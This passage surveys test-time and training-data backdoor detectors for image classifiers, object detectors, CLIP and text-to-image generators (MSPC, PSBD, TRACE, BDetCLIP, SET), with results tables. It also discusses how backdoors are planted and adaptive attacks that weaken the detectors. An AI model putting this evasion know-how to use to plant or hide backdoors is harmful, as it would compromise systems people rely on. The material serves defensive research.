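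Retraining supports this reading. When Pal and colleagues removed the flagged pictures from CIFAR-10 and trained again, accuracy under Blend fell from 88.3% to 79.3%. A model that never recognised one of the ten classes would lose about a tenth of its accuracy, leaving 79.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, where one class in 200 has little effect on the total, accuracy did not fall. The paper doesn't report false positives by class, so this remains an inference. If it is right, the very low attack success rates after retraining (0.5% for BadNets on CIFAR-10) are partly due to the model being trained on few examples of the target class.

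Missing a few poisoned pictures also does more harm in training data than at test time. On the 200-class ImageNet subset, MSPC detected 93.5% of the Blend pictures. The ones it missed made up about 0.65% of the original training set, and the trigger still worked 89.3% of the time on the retrained model. A test-time detector with the same detection rate would have let through only 6.5% of triggered inputs.

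Pal and colleagues also tested MSPC against an attacker who knows the mask. The attacker optimised a new trigger on a trained model until the average MSPC of triggered pictures fell from 0.99 to −0.72, slightly below the −0.68 of clean ones. The trigger still worked every time. But when they poisoned 10% of the data with it and trained a new model, MSPC detected it with an AUROC of 0.955. (The printed standard deviation of 0.333 must be an error, since scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.955 cannot vary that much.) Training had apparently made the trigger stable under scaling again, which suggests that the stability comes from how a model learns a trigger and not from the pattern itself. However, the attack may also have failed because the new model led to a different mask.

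### Training data: switching off part of the network

*PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) leaves the picture unchanged and disturbs the model, as IBD-PSC does. (This is a different group from the one that tested mirroring and noise.) When scoring, the defender turns on dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's activations to zero. Networks normally use dropout only during training.

Measuring how much the confidence varies between dropout runs failed in a pilot study. Under the WaNet attack, the confidence sometimes varied as much for poisoned pictures as for clean ones, or more. Also tripling the brightness did not help, and under WaNet it further narrowed the gap between poisoned and clean pictures.

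Plotting the predicted classes showed a clearer difference between clean and poisoned inputs. At a suitable dropout rate, about 80% of clean predictions changed in the BadNets and WaNet models, while almost none of the poisoned ones did. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the changed predictions moved to the target class. Predictions that stay in that class after moving vary little from run to run, which may be why the shift did not show up in the first measure.

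The final score, PSU, therefore compares the runs with the undisturbed prediction:

$$\mathrm{PSU}(x)=P_c(x;\theta)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}P_c(x;\theta'_i)$$

Here $c$ is the class the full model predicts, $P_c$ is the confidence in that class, and $\theta'_i$ is the model in the $i$-th of $k$ dropout runs. Suppose the full model gives a clean frog image 0.99 for "frog" and three dropout runs give 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. The image's PSU is 0.84. If the confidence for a triggered frog image goes from 1.00 to 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, its PSU is 0.02. The defender flags images with a low PSU.

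PSBD needs clean, unlabelled pictures, as many as 5% of the training set, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10. The defender raises the dropout rate until about 80% of the model's predictions on these pictures change, and chooses the rate at which the whole training set differs most from them. The threshold is then the 25th percentile of these pictures' PSU values.

The table gives the share of poisoned pictures caught, then the share of clean pictures flagged, averaged over seven attacks.

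| Dataset | PSBD | SCALE-UP's score | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% / 13.6% | 89.9% / 24.4% | 68.9% / 10.7% |
| GTSRB | 95.5% / 19.2% | 45.4% / 33.8% | 61.4% / 9.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.9% / 12.1% | 72.2% / 25.1% | 53.8% / 9.5% |

PSBD does best in the cases that SCALE-UP handles worst. On GTSRB under WaNet, it caught 99.6% of poisoned pictures, while SCALE-UP's score caught 12.9%. But PSBD also discards a lot of clean data. On CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 10%, a defender would throw away about 6,100 clean pictures to remove about 5,000 poisoned ones, based on PSBD's average rates. The PSBD paper leaves MSPC out of its comparison, although the PSBD and MSPC papers share two authors.

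The drift towards the target class resembles what the IBD-PSC theorem predicts for enlarged parameters, and dropout produces it more reliably than enlarging them by a factor of 1.5 did. But on Tiny ImageNet, clean predictions drifted mostly towards other classes. In a CIFAR-10 model without a backdoor, about 60% of the changed predictions went to class 3 (cats), as did some of IBD-PSC's disturbed predictions. Li and colleagues attribute the drift to "neuron bias", meaning that the model falls back on the class its neurons favour once dropout removes the evidence for an object. Training on a trigger strengthens that bias towards the target class.

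This also implies that PSBD, like SCALE-UP, may often flag clean pictures of the target class, but the PSBD paper does not report false alarms by class.

PSBD also withstood an adaptive attack that trained the model to have low PSU on all pictures, catching at least 96.7% of poisoned pictures under BadNets and WaNet. This is weak evidence about real attackers, though, because the defender trains the model in this setting, and an attacker who supplies only data cannot add a term to the loss.

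### Object detectors: changing the scene

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, so a backdoor can do more than change one label. A trigger can make a nonexistent person appear, make a real person vanish, or change the class of every object in the scene.

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, a detector that runs two tests, one for each basic effect. It needs the predicted boxes and their confidences but not the model's parameters.

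To detect triggers that make false objects appear, the defender faintly mixes 30 different background pictures into the input and measures how much the model's confidence in each detected object varies. Confidence in a clean object depends partly on its surroundings, so it drops when a car is shown against a volcano. Confidence in a trigger that the model mistakes for a person stays stable in any scene. Low variance is therefore suspicious, as consistent predictions are in SCALE-UP.

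Triggers that make objects vanish need a different test, because an undetected object has no confidence to track. TRACE pastes a small stop sign image at many positions and records whether the model detects it. On a clean image, the model detects the sign almost everywhere. Near such a trigger, the model's confidence in the sign drops sharply, then recovers when the sign covers the trigger. Covering the trigger can also bring back the hidden objects. High variance is therefore suspicious in this test, the reverse of the original rule.

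TRACE uses a stop sign because some ordinary objects with a uniform shape and colour are as steady across backgrounds as a trigger, so the first test would flag clean traffic scenes. TRACE filters out such objects by comparing them with reference pictures of their class, and then uses their steadiness in the second test.

The final score is the second variance minus the first, after both are mapped to the range from 0 to 1. The table gives the average AUROC over seven attacks on MS-COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes, for three object detectors.

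| Detector | YOLO | DETR | Faster-RCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.900 | 0.824 | 0.849 |
| Detector Cleanse | 0.657 | 0.635 | 0.633 |
| TeCo | 0.578 | 0.569 | 0.597 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.469 | 0.471 | 0.457 |

Detector Cleanse is an older defence made for object detection, similar to STRIP. SCALE-UP does no better than guessing on object detectors. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to SCALE-UP treating the whole image uniformly, which changes the objects and the background together.

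SCALE-UP's most informative failure is on an attack whose trigger is two ordinary objects appearing together, such as a person and an umbrella. Its AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.37, so it usually ranked clean images as more suspicious than triggered ones. The backdoor needs the model to recognise both objects, and brightening can make either one harder to recognise, so it should easily disrupt the model's response to the trigger. TRACE also did worst on this attack with all three models, though it still scored at least 0.75.

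An adaptive attacker can weaken TRACE by training the model to show the same variance with and without the trigger. Against a vanishing attack, a moderate penalty lowered the AUROC to 0.576, while the trigger still worked 75.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such attacks sacrifice too much, but that success rate may be enough for an attacker who wants a pedestrian to go undetected. The failed triggers cannot fully explain the drop in AUROC. If TRACE had ranked the successful triggers as well as before (0.88 with YOLO on MS-COCO) and the rest at chance, the AUROC would have been about 0.79.

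TRACE is also slow. At the recommended settings, it needs about 80 extra passes through the model per image (30 for the backgrounds and 50 for the stop signs), compared with five for SCALE-UP.

### Image-text models: changing the class descriptions

CLIP classifies a picture by converting it and a short text for each class into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and choosing the class whose text embedding is most similar to the picture's. A defender can therefore perturb the texts instead of the picture.

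Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, had GPT-4 write two kinds of text for each class. One describes the class in detail, such as the colour, fins and scales of a goldfish. The other names the class and adds an unrelated sentence, for instance about sunshine on a city street. The score adds up, over all classes, the difference between the picture's similarity to the two:

$$\Omega(x)=\sum_{j}\left[\cos\big(V(x),\,\bar T_j^{\text{detailed}}\big)-\cos\big(V(x),\,T_j^{\text{unrelated}}\big)\right]$$

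Here $V(x)$ is the picture's embedding, $\bar T_j^{\text{detailed}}$ is the average embedding of the detailed texts for class $j$, and $\cos$ measures similarity. A clean picture's similarity to the text changes when the wording changes. A triggered picture's embedding is only weakly related to meaningful descriptions, so its score stays small and the defender flags it.

BDetCLIP's rule resembles SCALE-UP's, but the predicted label need not stay the same. In one model with "banana" as the target class, the trigger worked 97.4% of the time with CLIP's usual short texts, 0.4% with the detailed texts and 78.5% with the unrelated ones. BDetCLIP still reached an AUROC of 0.931 on this model. A defender who could see only the predicted labels, and counted how many stayed the same, would have seen the trigger fail with the detailed texts.

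The table gives the average AUROC on ImageNet over four variants of BadNets and Blend, for CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image network.

| Target class | BDetCLIP | TeCo | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.964 | 0.945 | 0.716 |
| Banana | 0.946 | 0.890 | 0.743 |
| Basketball | 0.975 | 0.881 | 0.715 |

TeCo comes close to BDetCLIP and beats it on some Blend attacks. The methods differ more in speed. For 50,000 pictures, BDetCLIP took about three minutes, SCALE-UP took nine minutes, and TeCo took more than ten hours, even with only 12 of its 15 corruptions. BDetCLIP does not process altered copies of each picture.

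The wording matters, much as severity does for image corruptions. Allowing 30 words instead of 10 in the unrelated sentence cut the AUROC against Blend from 0.887 to 0.644. Niu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the lowest score among some clean pictures, so a single unusual picture determines it. Adding clean pictures can lower the threshold but never raise it, and a lower threshold makes the detector miss more triggered pictures.

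BadCLIP, an attack that targets CLIP specifically, was much harder to detect. BDetCLIP reached an AUROC of 0.694, SCALE-UP 0.669 and TeCo 0.443. Huang and colleagues measured 0.89 for TeCo against an attack called BadCLIP, but they used a different image network and may have tested a different attack, since at least two share that name. After a separate repair method had partly cleaned the model, BDetCLIP's AUROC rose to 0.909, although the trigger still worked 90.2% of the time.

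### Image generators: stronger reactions to the trigger

A text-to-image generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, a component called cross-attention controls how much each word of the prompt influences each part of the picture. Here the trigger is in the prompt, and it makes the model draw what the attacker chose.

The detector in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, called SET, multiplies the attention scores $S$ by a factor $\lambda$ before the model turns them into weights:

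$$R^{\lambda}=\mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

$V$ holds the content of the words, and softmax converts scores into weights that add up to 1. If two words have scores of 1 and 2, their weights are normally 0.27 and 0.73. Multiplying the scores by 0.2 changes the weights to 0.45 and 0.55, and multiplying them by 7 gives almost all the weight to the second word.

For each prompt, SET records how far each factor moves the output $R$ from its normal value, in several layers and over the first five denoising steps. These changes form the prompt's profile. A small network learns a compact region around a centre from the profiles of clean prompts, and SET flags any prompt whose profile falls outside it. Triggered prompts usually produced larger and less regular changes than clean ones, but the direction depended on the attack, so SET looks for unusual reactions rather than stable ones.

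The paper's theorem adds little to this. It shows that, for factors $\lambda$ close to 1, the average change grows as $\Gamma(\lambda-1)^2$, so the change differs between clean and triggered prompts if their values of $\Gamma$ differ. But it doesn't explain why $\Gamma$ would differ, and the detector uses factors from 0.2 to 20, which extend far from 1.

The table compares SET with UFID, an older detector that alters the prompt and checks whether the generated pictures stay consistent. Half of the prompts carried a trigger, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

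| Attack | How the attacker plants the backdoor | SET, AUROC | SET, accuracy | UFID, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Alters the text encoder | 0.996 | 97.9% | 0.374 |
| VillanDiffusion | Fine-tunes the denoising network | 0.996 | 96.9% | 0.999 |
| BadT2I | Poisons the training data | 0.999 | 99.3% | 0.287 |
| EvilEdit | Edits the attention parameters | 0.834 | 65.1% | 0.490 |
| IBA | Alters the text encoder; the trigger is a sentence structure | 0.929 | 64.9% | 0.137 |

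UFID is the closest counterpart to SCALE-UP here, and it works on one of five attacks. On three others it scores well below 0.5. Reversing its detection score would not fix this, because its result on VillanDiffusion would fall from 0.999 to 0.001.

SET doesn't require choosing a direction, but its learned boundary is poor against the two hardest attacks. For IBA, the AUROC is 0.929 but the accuracy is only 64.9%. The EvilEdit result may also be too favourable. The triggered prompts all mentioned a cat (one example trigger was "beautiful cat"), while the clean prompts were random captions, so a detector that reacted to cats would have scored well without detecting the backdoor.

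### Why the direction changes

The shortcut explanation accounts for much of this pattern. It predicts steadiness when a trigger directly produces the output the defender watches, as with a poisoned training picture under dropout or a ghost person in front of a new background. A vanishing trigger disrupts recognition of the stop sign the defender is watching, so the output becomes less steady. With the person and the umbrella, the objects themselves are the trigger, so damaging them removes the effect.

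The explanation fits image generators less well. SET's scaling acts on the connection between the prompt and the picture, which the trigger must also use, so a strong reaction to scaling is plausible. But the explanation does not predict why UFID's score should shift in one direction for VillanDiffusion and in the opposite direction for Rickrolling, BadT2I and IBA.
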